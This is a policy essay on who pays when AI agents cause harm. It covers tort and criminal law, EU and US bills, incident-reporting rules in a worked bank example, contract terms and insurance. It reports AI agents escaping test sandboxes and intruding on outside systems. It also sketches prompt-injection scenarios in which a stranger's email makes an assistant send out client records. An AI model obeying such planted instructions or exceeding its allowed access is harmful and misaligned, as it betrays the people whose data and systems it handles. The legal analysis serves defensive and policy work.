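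There is some evidence that developers are in the best position to prevent harm from AI agents that exceed their operators' intentions during tests. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament about such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. He said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", and that the organisations affected had all met the cybersecurity standards in their jurisdictions. If he is right, the victims had done what the rules required, and it was up to the testers to take the obvious remaining precautions.

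Liability for prompt injection is less clear-cut. The software company can add a confirmation step, but the accountancy firm decides whether the assistant can read every client's invoices. A rule that always makes the developer liable may give the firm too little reason to restrict access.

American courts adopted strict liability for ordinary products partly for these reasons. In 1944 California's highest court upheld an award to Gloria Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in it. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong, but the court allowed the jury to infer carelessness. Justice Roger Traynor would have held the bottler liable without fault, because manufacturers can guard against hazards that customers cannot. The court adopted strict product liability in 1963. The change took nineteen years, but judges made it without new legislation, which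 supports the view that existing law is enough.

The original English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* nearly fits escaping AI. In 1860 a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts held him liable although he had not been careless himself. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the reservoir with OpenAI's sandbox, but explains that the rule now covers only isolated escapes from land. The rule also has an exception for the acts of strangers. In 1913 a Melbourne landlord avoided liability for a flood because somebody had deliberately blocked a basin and left the tap running. The same exception could apply to prompt injection, data poisoning and weight theft, which all involve a stranger's act.

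In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that explicitly covered interference by third parties. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that caused a provable financial loss. Operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, with one exception. They would also have had to compensate the victim if a third party had interfered with the system and could not be traced or had no money.

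That would have covered prompt injection and arguably data poisoning, but not weight theft, because the thief operates the stolen copy. It may or may not have covered the caterer, since the text did not make clear that a financial loss alone was enough. The Commission instead proposed the milder AI Liability Directive, which some members of the Parliament now want to revive.

### A possible gap in UK criminal law

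The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same problem of intent as the American CFAA. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether conduct like OpenAI's would be an offence in the UK. Section 1 of the Act applies to a person who makes a computer perform a function, intending to gain access that they know is unauthorised, and a developer whose agents escape from a test does not intend to gain such access.

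Section 3 looks more promising because it mentions recklessness. It covers a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it will impair the computer. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which could cover the use of an agent. But HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) argues that recklessness here concerns only the harm the act may do. A hacker who knowingly enters a hospital's server without caring whether it crashes is reckless in this sense, but a developer that doesn't know its agent is attacking the hospital does not seem to be, however badly it ran the test.

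Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law, and asks whether it should be an offence to "negligently or recklessly release" a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offence would have a precedent in Britain, where the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it an offence for an employer to expose the public to avoidable risks to their health or safety, whatever the employer intended.

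Such an offence would catch careless testing more easily than the three attacks. The stranger who hijacks the email assistant to get the invoices and the contractor who copies weights without permission probably already commit section 1 offences. A seller who invents crash-test results and posts them on a forum he is entitled to use may be committing fraud, but he has not broken into a computer system. The careless companies in these cases commit no computer offence. A law on releasing dangerous systems might cover the maker of a hijackable assistant, depending on its wording. It would not obviously cover a developer that never released its model but failed to secure it.

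One reason for caution is that a broad offence could expose the scientists who test models for the government. The AI Security Institute had an incident of its own, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. HSF Kramer also think civil claims present fewer conceptual difficulties, because courts can ask the usual questions about duty, breach and causation. Courts have not yet tested whether a company is liable for a rogue agent as it would be for a rogue employee. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published a statement in July 2026 on liability for AI harms in England and Wales, but such statements do not bind the courts.

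The government plans to amend the Computer Misuse Act through the National Security Bill. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026) describes new police powers, an order restricting the behaviour of cyber criminals, and changes that would make security professionals' work easier. The announced plans do not include an offence of reckless release. Protecting security researchers could conflict with such an offence, since they also run tools that can break into computers.

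### What the current proposals would do

The proposals differ in who would pay, and also in whether the money would go to victims.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what | What somebody must prove | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators (European Parliament, 2020) | Operators of high-risk AI systems | Death, injury, property damage and some serious financial harm | The harm and its cause, but not fault | The Commission did not adopt it |
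| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Whoever was at fault | Any loss that national law compensates | Fault, with help from disclosure and presumptions | The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |
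| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The largest AI companies, to the government | Failing to maintain a shutdown capability, report incidents or obey an order | A breach of the Act | In the House since 23 July 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Organisations behind critical services, to the government | Poor security or failure to report | A breach of the security rules | In Parliament, with a major vote due on 24 November 2026 |

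The AI LEAD Act is the only bill that would give victims a new claim and could still become law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Two more senators joined them in March 2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would help the caterer considerably. It counts financial injury as harm, and it could make a developer strictly liable for a dangerous defect even to someone who never bought the product. The software company counts as a developer because it designed and produced the assistant. It could not avoid liability by calling the stranger's email a modification of the product, since that defence covers only changes a deployer makes. The caterer would still have to show that the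 assistant was defective. If she argued that it was carelessly designed, she would usually need to identify a reasonable alternative, such as the confirmation step.

The bill also helps with poisoned data. It defines a product's design to include the selection of training data, so the parent could argue that the developer was careless to use an unchecked forum. In a claim over careless design, a court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, much as the court did for Escola. The incident would have to be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and a wrong recommendation might not qualify, because chatbots also make mistakes with good data.

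The bill largely does not cover the theft of model weights. The claims it allows concern a product's design, warnings, promises and condition when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer never sold the stolen copy, and a poorly secured server is not part of a model's design.

The bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but its section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. Hugging Face would probably need a public official to sue on its behalf. A deployer that used the product as intended could leave the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. The accountancy firm would therefore owe nothing under the bill for giving the assistant too much access, although the caterer could still try a claim under state law.

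The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, takes a different approach. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a very expensive model to be able to shut it down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Victims would receive none of this money and would gain no right to sue.

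The bill covers "loss-of-control" incidents, in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Taken literally, this definition includes an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email, and perhaps a model acting on poisoned data. Cutting off access would help in both cases, but not when weights are stolen, because the developer cannot cut off access to a copy running on the thief's computer.

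Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. That might exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which has done the most to bring such bills to public attention. A draft of the bill dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the drafters may not have considered an escape from a test. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents are loose on the internet, but the wording does not settle this. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identifies a similar but wider problem with serious incidents in testing or training that pose no imminent catastrophe.

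Other American bills are mainly about oversight. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had already introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, which would make developers report safety incidents. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the security of services such as health, energy and transport. A hospital whose agent is hijacked might have breached its duties under the bill, and a similar question could arise if its data were poisoned. The bill would not cover an ordinary accountancy firm, or a developer whose model weights are stolen, unless the developer also provided a covered service.

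Ministers are considering additional measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions reporting near misses and protecting against agents that evade human control, but it contains no plan to change who compensates victims.

### Objections and replies

Modern Action, a site that summarises arguments about American bills, lists higher compliance costs and the burden on small developers among the objections to the AI LEAD Act. The bill's wording supports the concern about small developers, because it has no size threshold and its definition of a developer includes anyone who codes a product for other people to use. A volunteer who publishes a free add-on for AI assistants could face strict liability for a defect in it.

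The sponsors reply that liability makes companies design for safety. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin tells AI companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". This reply is reasonable for a large company but not for the volunteer. The PLD exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the AI Kill Switch Act applies only above its revenue threshold. Either approach would protect the volunteer but would leave some victims with nobody to sue.

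The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law over harm that happened before. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* raises concerns about fairness and due process. The economic argument does not justify this provision, because a company cannot go back and take precautions.

Other critics think it is too early to legislate and would rather first see how courts use the PLD. Waiting is sensible for injuries and damaged property, but the case for it is weak for losses like the caterer's, because the PLD excludes them and rulings under it will not show how well they are compensated.

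The objection that liability encourages secrecy is harder to answer. A company that expects lawsuits may keep fewer records and publish less about its failures, so others would learn less from them. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on records of which safeguards were in place and why. This gives companies a reason to keep good records if they are careful and few records if they are careless.

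Supporters can point to ways of reducing the problem. The AI Liability Directive would have discouraged companies from withholding evidence by having courts presume a breach if they did. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' reports from freedom of information laws and make voluntary disclosure a factor in setting penalties. Strict liability also gives companies less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, since they pay whether or not they were careless. But it gives them more reason to hide the incident itself, especially from victims who have not noticed it.

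## The case that overlapping rules are the problem

Some critics think the problem is that there are too many of these laws. If several authorities are responsible for the same failure, each can assume that another is dealing with it. Something like this happened in Iowa before August 2010, when two producers recalled more than half a billion eggs over a salmonella outbreak that made nearly 2,000 people ill. US Department of Agriculture staff at one producer's plant had noted dirt and insects, but their job was to grade eggs by size and quality. The Food and Drug Administration was responsible for the safety of whole eggs, and the graders did not tell it what they had seen.

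Companies may have to report one attack to several authorities. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes laws with similar but not identical deadlines and information requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to simplify these rules, points out that the people who write the reports are usually also trying to contain the attack.

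The authorities also have trouble working together. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors found that the bodies that respond to large cyberattacks lacked formally defined roles, and that a Commission centre was duplicating ENISA's monitoring work. But the auditors also blamed late national laws under NIS2 and secrecy rules that limit what governments can share, and merging reporting duties would fix neither problem.

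### A hijacked bank assistant, hour by hour

Suppose a bank's staff use an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. A software company sells the assistant under its own brand and runs its servers, but the assistant uses another company's model. The bank's employees install the program on their computers. On Monday night, a stranger's email arrives with a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it, sending the records of 4,000 customers to an outside address.

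At 09:00 on Tuesday the bank's security team confirms the leak. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU regulation on financial firms' IT, the bank must tell its financial supervisor about any major incident. It must do so within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning about it.

It isn't obvious whether the incident is major. An incident that affects critical services is major if somebody gained malicious, unauthorised access to the bank's systems and data may be lost as a result. But the stranger only sent an email, and the assistant used access that the bank had given it. If that doesn't count as unauthorised access, the incident must cross two of several other thresholds to be major. The loss of confidential data would probably meet one and damage to the bank's reputation another. If the bank classifies the incident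 as major at 13:00, its first report is due by 17:00 the same day.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank has 72 hours, until 09:00 on Friday, to notify the data protection authority. It must also tell customers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk.

The software company's reporting deadlines start running later. The bank telephones it on Tuesday morning, and by 15:00 its engineers are fairly sure that an attacker has exploited the product. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". The company must therefore send an early warning under the CRA by 15:00 on Wednesday and a fuller notification by 15:00 on Friday. Both go through ENISA's reporting platform to ENISA and a national response team, the public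 body that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. This assumes that the hijacking involves what the CRA defines as a vulnerability or a severe incident, which lawyers can dispute. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the company would generally not have to report under the CRA if the bank's staff used the assistant only through a web browser.

NIS2 adds no reporting duties for the bank, because DORA's reporting rules replace NIS2's for financial firms. NIS2 does apply to the software company, which provides a managed IT service and is large enough to be covered. For such services, a breach of confidentiality counts as significant if the provider suspects a malicious act caused it. The company must therefore send another early warning on Wednesday and another notification on Friday, perhaps to the same response team that receives its CRA reports.

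The AI Act requires no report from the bank or the software company, because an assistant that answers emails is not normally high-risk. If it assessed loan applications, its provider would have to report serious incidents once the high-risk duties apply. A leak of personal data might count as a serious incident if it breached the laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents if its model is among the most capable, but the developer may not know about the leak.

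| Law | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The bank to its financial supervisor | A major IT incident | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report within a month of the last update |
| GDPR | The bank to the data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness |
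| GDPR | The software company, which handles the data for the bank, to the bank | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| CRA | The software company to a national response team and ENISA | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours and 72 hours after awareness; a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
| CRA | The software company to a national response team and ENISA | A severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours and 72 hours after awareness; a final report within a month of the 72-hour report |
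| NIS2 | The software company to a national response team or NIS2 authority | A significant incident | 24 hours and 72 hours after awareness; a final report within a month of the 72-hour report |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider to a market surveillance authority | A serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
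| AI Act, most capable models | The developer to the Commission's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious security breach such as stolen weights |

By 17:00 on Friday, 80 hours after the bank confirmed the leak, the two companies have made seven filings: two under DORA, one under the GDPR, two under the CRA and two under NIS2. Three final reports are still to come. The CRA report could take a while because its 14-day deadline starts only when a fix or mitigation is available, and no complete fix for prompt injection exists. The company filing it can start the 14 days with a partial measure, such as asking staff to confirm before the assistant sends records outside the bank.

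The seven filings go to authorities with different concerns. The financial supervisor wants to know whether the bank's IT is resilient, the data protection authority wants to know whether the bank protected its customers' data, and the response team wants to know whether the product endangers other users. Somebody also needs to ask why an assistant that reads emails from strangers could send out thousands of records. Any of the three authorities could ask this, but each could reasonably think that another already had.

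American companies also answer to many authorities. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Banks must tell their federal regulator within 36 hours about incidents that seriously disrupt their operations. A leak that disrupts nothing might not qualify, but separate guidance asks banks to report misuse of sensitive customer information as soon as possible. Listed companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and every state has its own law on notifying people whose data leaked. California's SB 53 gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but leaked bank records would not count as one.

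The UK has kept the GDPR's 72-hour reporting limit. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require the organisations it covers to file reports within 24 and 72 hours.

### What nobody has to report

If a filter catches the stranger's instruction and no records leave the bank, no EU rule requires anyone to report the attempt. DORA, NIS2 and the CRA allow voluntary reports of threats or near misses, but a busy security team has little reason to write one, even though it might help another bank block the same email.

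Weaknesses that only friendly researchers have exploited can also go unreported. The CRA's definition of an exploited vulnerability requires reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" abused the weakness without the system owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). If the bank hires a tester who hijacks the assistant, the software company has no exploited vulnerability to report, even if the same trick would work against every other customer.

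A weakness in a shared model raises a similar problem. Suppose a hundred manufacturers each use the model in a product, and an attacker exploits the weakness in one of those products. Addleshaw Goddard explain that a manufacturer must report a flaw in somebody else's component only if an attacker has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product, so the other 99 manufacturers may choose whether to report it. The CRA also requires a manufacturer to warn whoever maintains the component, unless the maintainer already knows. But that duty starts only in December 2027, and it would help here only if a model on the developer's servers counts as a component.

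### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two simplification laws with similar names. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, is already in force. The other, called simply the Digital Omnibus, deals with data protection and incident reporting and is not yet law.

The Commission wants ENISA to run a single entry point where a company could meet several reporting duties with one submission. It would cover NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and laws on critical infrastructure and digital identity, with electricity and aviation rules to follow. It would not cover the AI Act. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks for the Act to be added, and for one reporting template and better-aligned deadlines.

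The portal would change how companies send reports, but mostly not when or why they have to send them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the triggers, contents and deadlines for NIS2 reports would stay the same. The bank in the example would still have to send its supervisor a report on Tuesday afternoon, when it might not yet know enough to complete its report to the data protection authority. The software company would still have to make its own reports. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* says that financial firms have raised a similar concern.

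The GDPR is the exception. The Commission would extend its deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026. The bank would have until Saturday morning instead of Friday, but the GDPR's deadline would no longer match the 72-hour limits in NIS2 and the CRA. Conventus Law regrets that companies that handle data for others, such as the software company, would still have to pass on every breach, whatever the risk.

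Many governments dislike the idea of an EU portal. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (March 2026) that it would make reporting more complicated. They said that national response teams help victims as well as collecting their reports, and that most companies operate in only one or a few countries. They also warned that a single store of 27 countries' weaknesses would be a tempting target. They would rather align deadlines, templates and definitions first, and have ENISA run a website that tells companies where to report.

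The member states largely adopted this approach on 21 October. They want an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Denmark told the Council of the EU that it "would have preferred a stronger simplification mandate". Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done by late October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

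A national portal would help the bank in the example if the bank and the software company operated in the same country. It would help less for a group with subsidiaries in ten countries, which may have to report one attack in several of them. The six governments' plan to align deadlines would address more of the problem than either kind of portal, but it would require amending several laws.

### How much the duplication costs

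The Commission's staff document cites a survey in which 82% of organisations said they had to notify more than one authority after a cyber incident. The figure supports the complaint about duplication, but it does not measure how much work the extra notifications involve.

The Commission assumes that reporting one incident takes 12 hours of staff time, worth about €440. It estimates that at least 160,000 organisations fall under more than one reporting law, and it derives an average of 1.18 incidents per organisation per year from a survey of more than 4,000 organisations by Cloudflare, which sells security services. Multiplying the cost per incident by the number of organisations and the incident rate gives about €83 million a year. The Commission expects a single entry point to halve that, saving €41.5 million, because most organisations would file once instead of at least twice.

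That is about €260 a year for each organisation, and even this estimate may be too high. The 12 hours include finding out which laws apply and collecting the facts, and a portal that doesn't change what triggers a report would not halve that work. But the estimate leaves out the cost of lawyers and software. Small and medium-sized businesses told the Commission that reporting an incident could cost them from €500 to €35,000.

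The number of incidents is an even bigger uncertainty. The €41.5 million saving assumes that organisations report about 188,800 incidents a year, but ENISA's database recorded only 1,340 reports for 2024. With that number, the saving falls to €294,800. Many of the incidents in Cloudflare's survey were probably too minor to report, and many countries had not yet put NIS2 into law. But the Commission itself considers under-reporting a long-standing problem. If it is right, unreported attacks may be a bigger problem than duplicated reports.

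The Commission hopes that simpler reporting will also bring in more reports. It expects an EU portal to cost €6 million to build, against about €15 million for separate national ones, so the national portals that member states prefer could cost more unless they can use ones they already have. In a 2025 consultation, companies and business associations rated a national portal for all the relevant laws slightly more effective than an EU one, at 4.78 out of 6 against 4.62.

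### The first months of CRA reporting

The CRA's reporting platform is an early test of whether a single submission can work. A manufacturer reports once, and its national response team forwards the report to teams in other countries where the product is sold. The platform was live by 14 September, three days after the reporting duty began, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Brombach had written on 3 September that it was not yet available, so manufacturers had little time to practise.

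Companies also have to fill in the forms by hand, because ENISA does not yet offer a way for their systems to file reports automatically (TechInformed, 2026). The maximum fine for breaking the CRA is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

ENISA does not appear to have published any count of reports by early December, so it is too early to say whether manufacturers are reporting hijacked AI systems or whether the response teams are passing the information on quickly enough to help.

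### Why some overlap is useful

Simplifying the rules by removing duplicated duties would still leave gaps where no duty exists. A better portal would not require anyone to report the attack that the bank's filter stopped. It also would not compensate anyone, because the reports go to authorities and none of these reporting duties requires paying victims.

Overlapping rules can also ensure that authorities hear about an incident when one company fails to report it. Suppose the software company decides that its assistant has no vulnerability because the model worked as designed, and sends nothing under the CRA. The authorities still learn about the leak from the bank's reports. If the bank had to report only under DORA and wrongly decided that the incident was not major, the authorities might not hear of it at all.

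Germany's competition authority provided a backstop of this kind in 2019, when it ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different sources without their consent. Facebook's lead privacy regulator was Ireland's data protection authority, and Facebook argued that a competition authority had no power to apply the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority could consider the GDPR when deciding whether a company had abused its market power, but had to consult the privacy regulators and respect their decisions.

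EU cyber law already coordinates overlapping rules in several places. DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for banks. NIS2 authorities must tell data protection authorities about failings that could involve a personal data breach, and may not fine a company for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined. For a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA, the authority that enforces the AI Act enforces the CRA too. Rules like these address the complaint that nobody is in charge, and they don't remove any duties.

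The Commission's plan to simplify the GDPR by making only high-risk breaches reportable would remove a check on organisations' own risk assessments. At present, a bank that thinks a leak poses some risk, but not a high one, must tell the data protection authority but not its customers. The authority can disagree and order the bank to tell them. Under the plan, the bank's assessment would usually be final, because the authority would not know about the leak. Customers might then find out only when somebody used their details.

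Overlap is mainly a problem for large, heavily regulated companies like the bank. The accountancy firm whose assistant forwarded the caterer's invoices is not a financial firm under DORA and would not normally fall under NIS2. It would probably have to report only to the data protection authority.

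## The case for leaving it to contracts and insurance

Reporting the leak to the data protection authority does not get the caterer her money back. But the accountancy firm has a contract with the software company, which has one with the developer, and all three probably have insurance. People who favour private arrangements would use those contracts to determine which company bears a loss, and rely on insurers to spread it.

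The companies know far more about the assistant than a legislator could. The software company can measure how often strangers' instructions get through, and the firm knows which inboxes the assistant can read. They can assign the risk to whichever company can reduce it at lower cost and adjust the price to match. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who the law initially makes liable.

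Contracts can also keep up with the technology. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, already have a section on its personal agents, called dots. The Commission proposed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2021, but they will not begin until December 2027.

Insurance can give a firm a financial reason to buy safer products. An insurer can charge the firm less, for example, if its AI assistant asks for confirmation before it sends invoices to a new address. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American medicine. Malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled their claims data, worked out safer practices, and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the programme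 was not the only cause.

Because prompt injection has no complete fix, some losses will remain however careful everyone is. Insurance suits this kind of risk because many firms each pay a small premium to cover the large losses of a few.

### What the AI companies' terms provide

AI companies write the terms, and most customers simply accept them. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for the actions agents take and the content they share "on your behalf". Users must also supervise the agents, set limits and take responsibility for purchases. The clause has no exception for an agent that a stranger has hijacked.

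| Terms | Who answers for what happens on the account | Most the AI company will pay | Who covers claims by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | The customer | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities | OpenAI for intellectual property; the customer for its own applications, its content and misuse |
| Anthropic, business | The customer | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Anthropic for intellectual property; the customer for its inputs and misuse |
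| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | The user | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Business users only |
| OpenAI, individuals in Europe | The user | No fixed cap for consumers; 12 months' fees or $100 for business use | Business users only |
| Anthropic, consumers | The user | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | The user |

The business terms matter most to the software company, because it buys the model. Suppose it pays the developer €60,000 a year, and its customers and their clients lose €400,000 to hijackings. Even if the company compensated them all and then proved that the developer had broken the contract, the terms would normally cap its recovery at €60,000. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also apply this cap to claims for negligence and strict product liability, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data.

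An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal bill, and here the indemnities mostly favour the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI will both defend business customers against claims that the model infringes intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about hijacking. If the caterer sued Anthropic over an assistant built on its model, Anthropic could argue that the stranger's email was one of the software company's "inputs" and ask that company to defend the claim. OpenAI could make the same request on the grounds that the assistant is the customer's application. The cap does not apply to these indemnities, so the software company could owe the developer far more than the developer could owe it. A court might still refuse to make the software company pay for the developer's carelessness, and Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims arising from its own breach of the contract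 or the law.

OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement is slightly more generous if OpenAI fails to provide the security measures it promised. The customer can then claim indirect losses as well, but only up to the cap. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such agreements, found the same 12-month cap in the version dated 1 January 2026. The security exception would probably not help after a prompt injection, because the stranger doesn't have to break into OpenAI's systems. The agreement also disclaims security failures caused by customer or third-party content, which probably includes the stranger's email.

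Consumers outside Europe can recover very little from the AI company. If a hijacked agent spends $3,000 of a $20-a-month subscriber's money, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's liability at $240, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap it at $120. Payment rules may let the subscriber recover more from a bank. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users also agree to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use of its services, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

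### Where the law overrides the terms

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* show how much difference consumer law can make. They promise consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK reasonable skill and care, set no fixed cap on liability, and let them sue in their local courts. OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable, but not for events beyond its reasonable control. A consumer could argue that everybody in the industry foresees prompt injection, and OpenAI could reply that it doesn't control what strangers write. An accountant who uses the same service for work is subject to the cap, the indemnity and Californian law.

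Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of an EU consumer. Two people coded each service's terms separately and resolved their differences. All six services disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none gave any assurance about accuracy or performance. The researchers argue that such terms are potentially unfair, but only a court can decide that a particular term does not bind.

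For some losses, the law already settles whether a contract can limit liability. The PLD does not let a manufacturer use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap could not limit a valid claim for destroyed family photographs. UK law forbids businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. California law does not let a company limit its liability for wilful harm, but it generally allows commercial contracts to cap liability for ordinary negligence.

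Businesses have less protection. In the UK, a clause in standard terms that limits liability for negligence must be reasonable, and German courts also review standard terms between companies. But if the contract specifies Californian law, a European accountancy firm may first have to persuade a court that the rules of the firm's own country apply.

### How insurance treats a hijacked agent

The developer's contract shifts most of the loss back to its customers, so they need to know whether their insurance will pay. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide, calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for now. Many insurers treat attacks on AI like other data breaches and frauds, so a cyber policy might pay for investigating the leak, notifying clients and settling their claims.

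The policy's wording could still lead to a dispute over cover. If the policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer could argue that the firm had given the assistant the access it used. The bank had the same difficulty classifying its incident. Fraud cover may apply only if somebody deceived an employee, and the assistant is not an employee.

Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in a firm's services, and a version called technology errors and omissions covers software companies. The caterer's claim could fall under her accountant's professional liability policy if she blames the accountant, or under the software company's policy if she blames the assistant's design. Fenwick reports that some insurers now refuse to cover what AI systems produce. Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional and management policies. It excludes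 claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A professional policy with that exclusion probably wouldn't cover the caterer's claim.

General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. It would not normally cover the caterer's loss, because that loss is purely financial. It would be relevant if a stranger hijacked an agent that runs a building's heating and turned the heating off in January, causing a pipe to burst and flood the flat below.

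Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes policy wording that much of the industry uses, published three. One removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which would include almost any agent built on a language model.

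The exclusions are optional, and nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use them. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted in Independent Agent that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he sells a policy meant to fill the gap they leave. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, did not know in July how many insurers had adopted them. No court has interpreted them in a leading case.

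Insurers say they are pulling back because they cannot see how the systems reach their answers, struggle to model losses, and fear that one failure could affect many customers. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Lawsuits also rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study that the magazine cites. Most of these cases concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from them about the cost of a hijacking.

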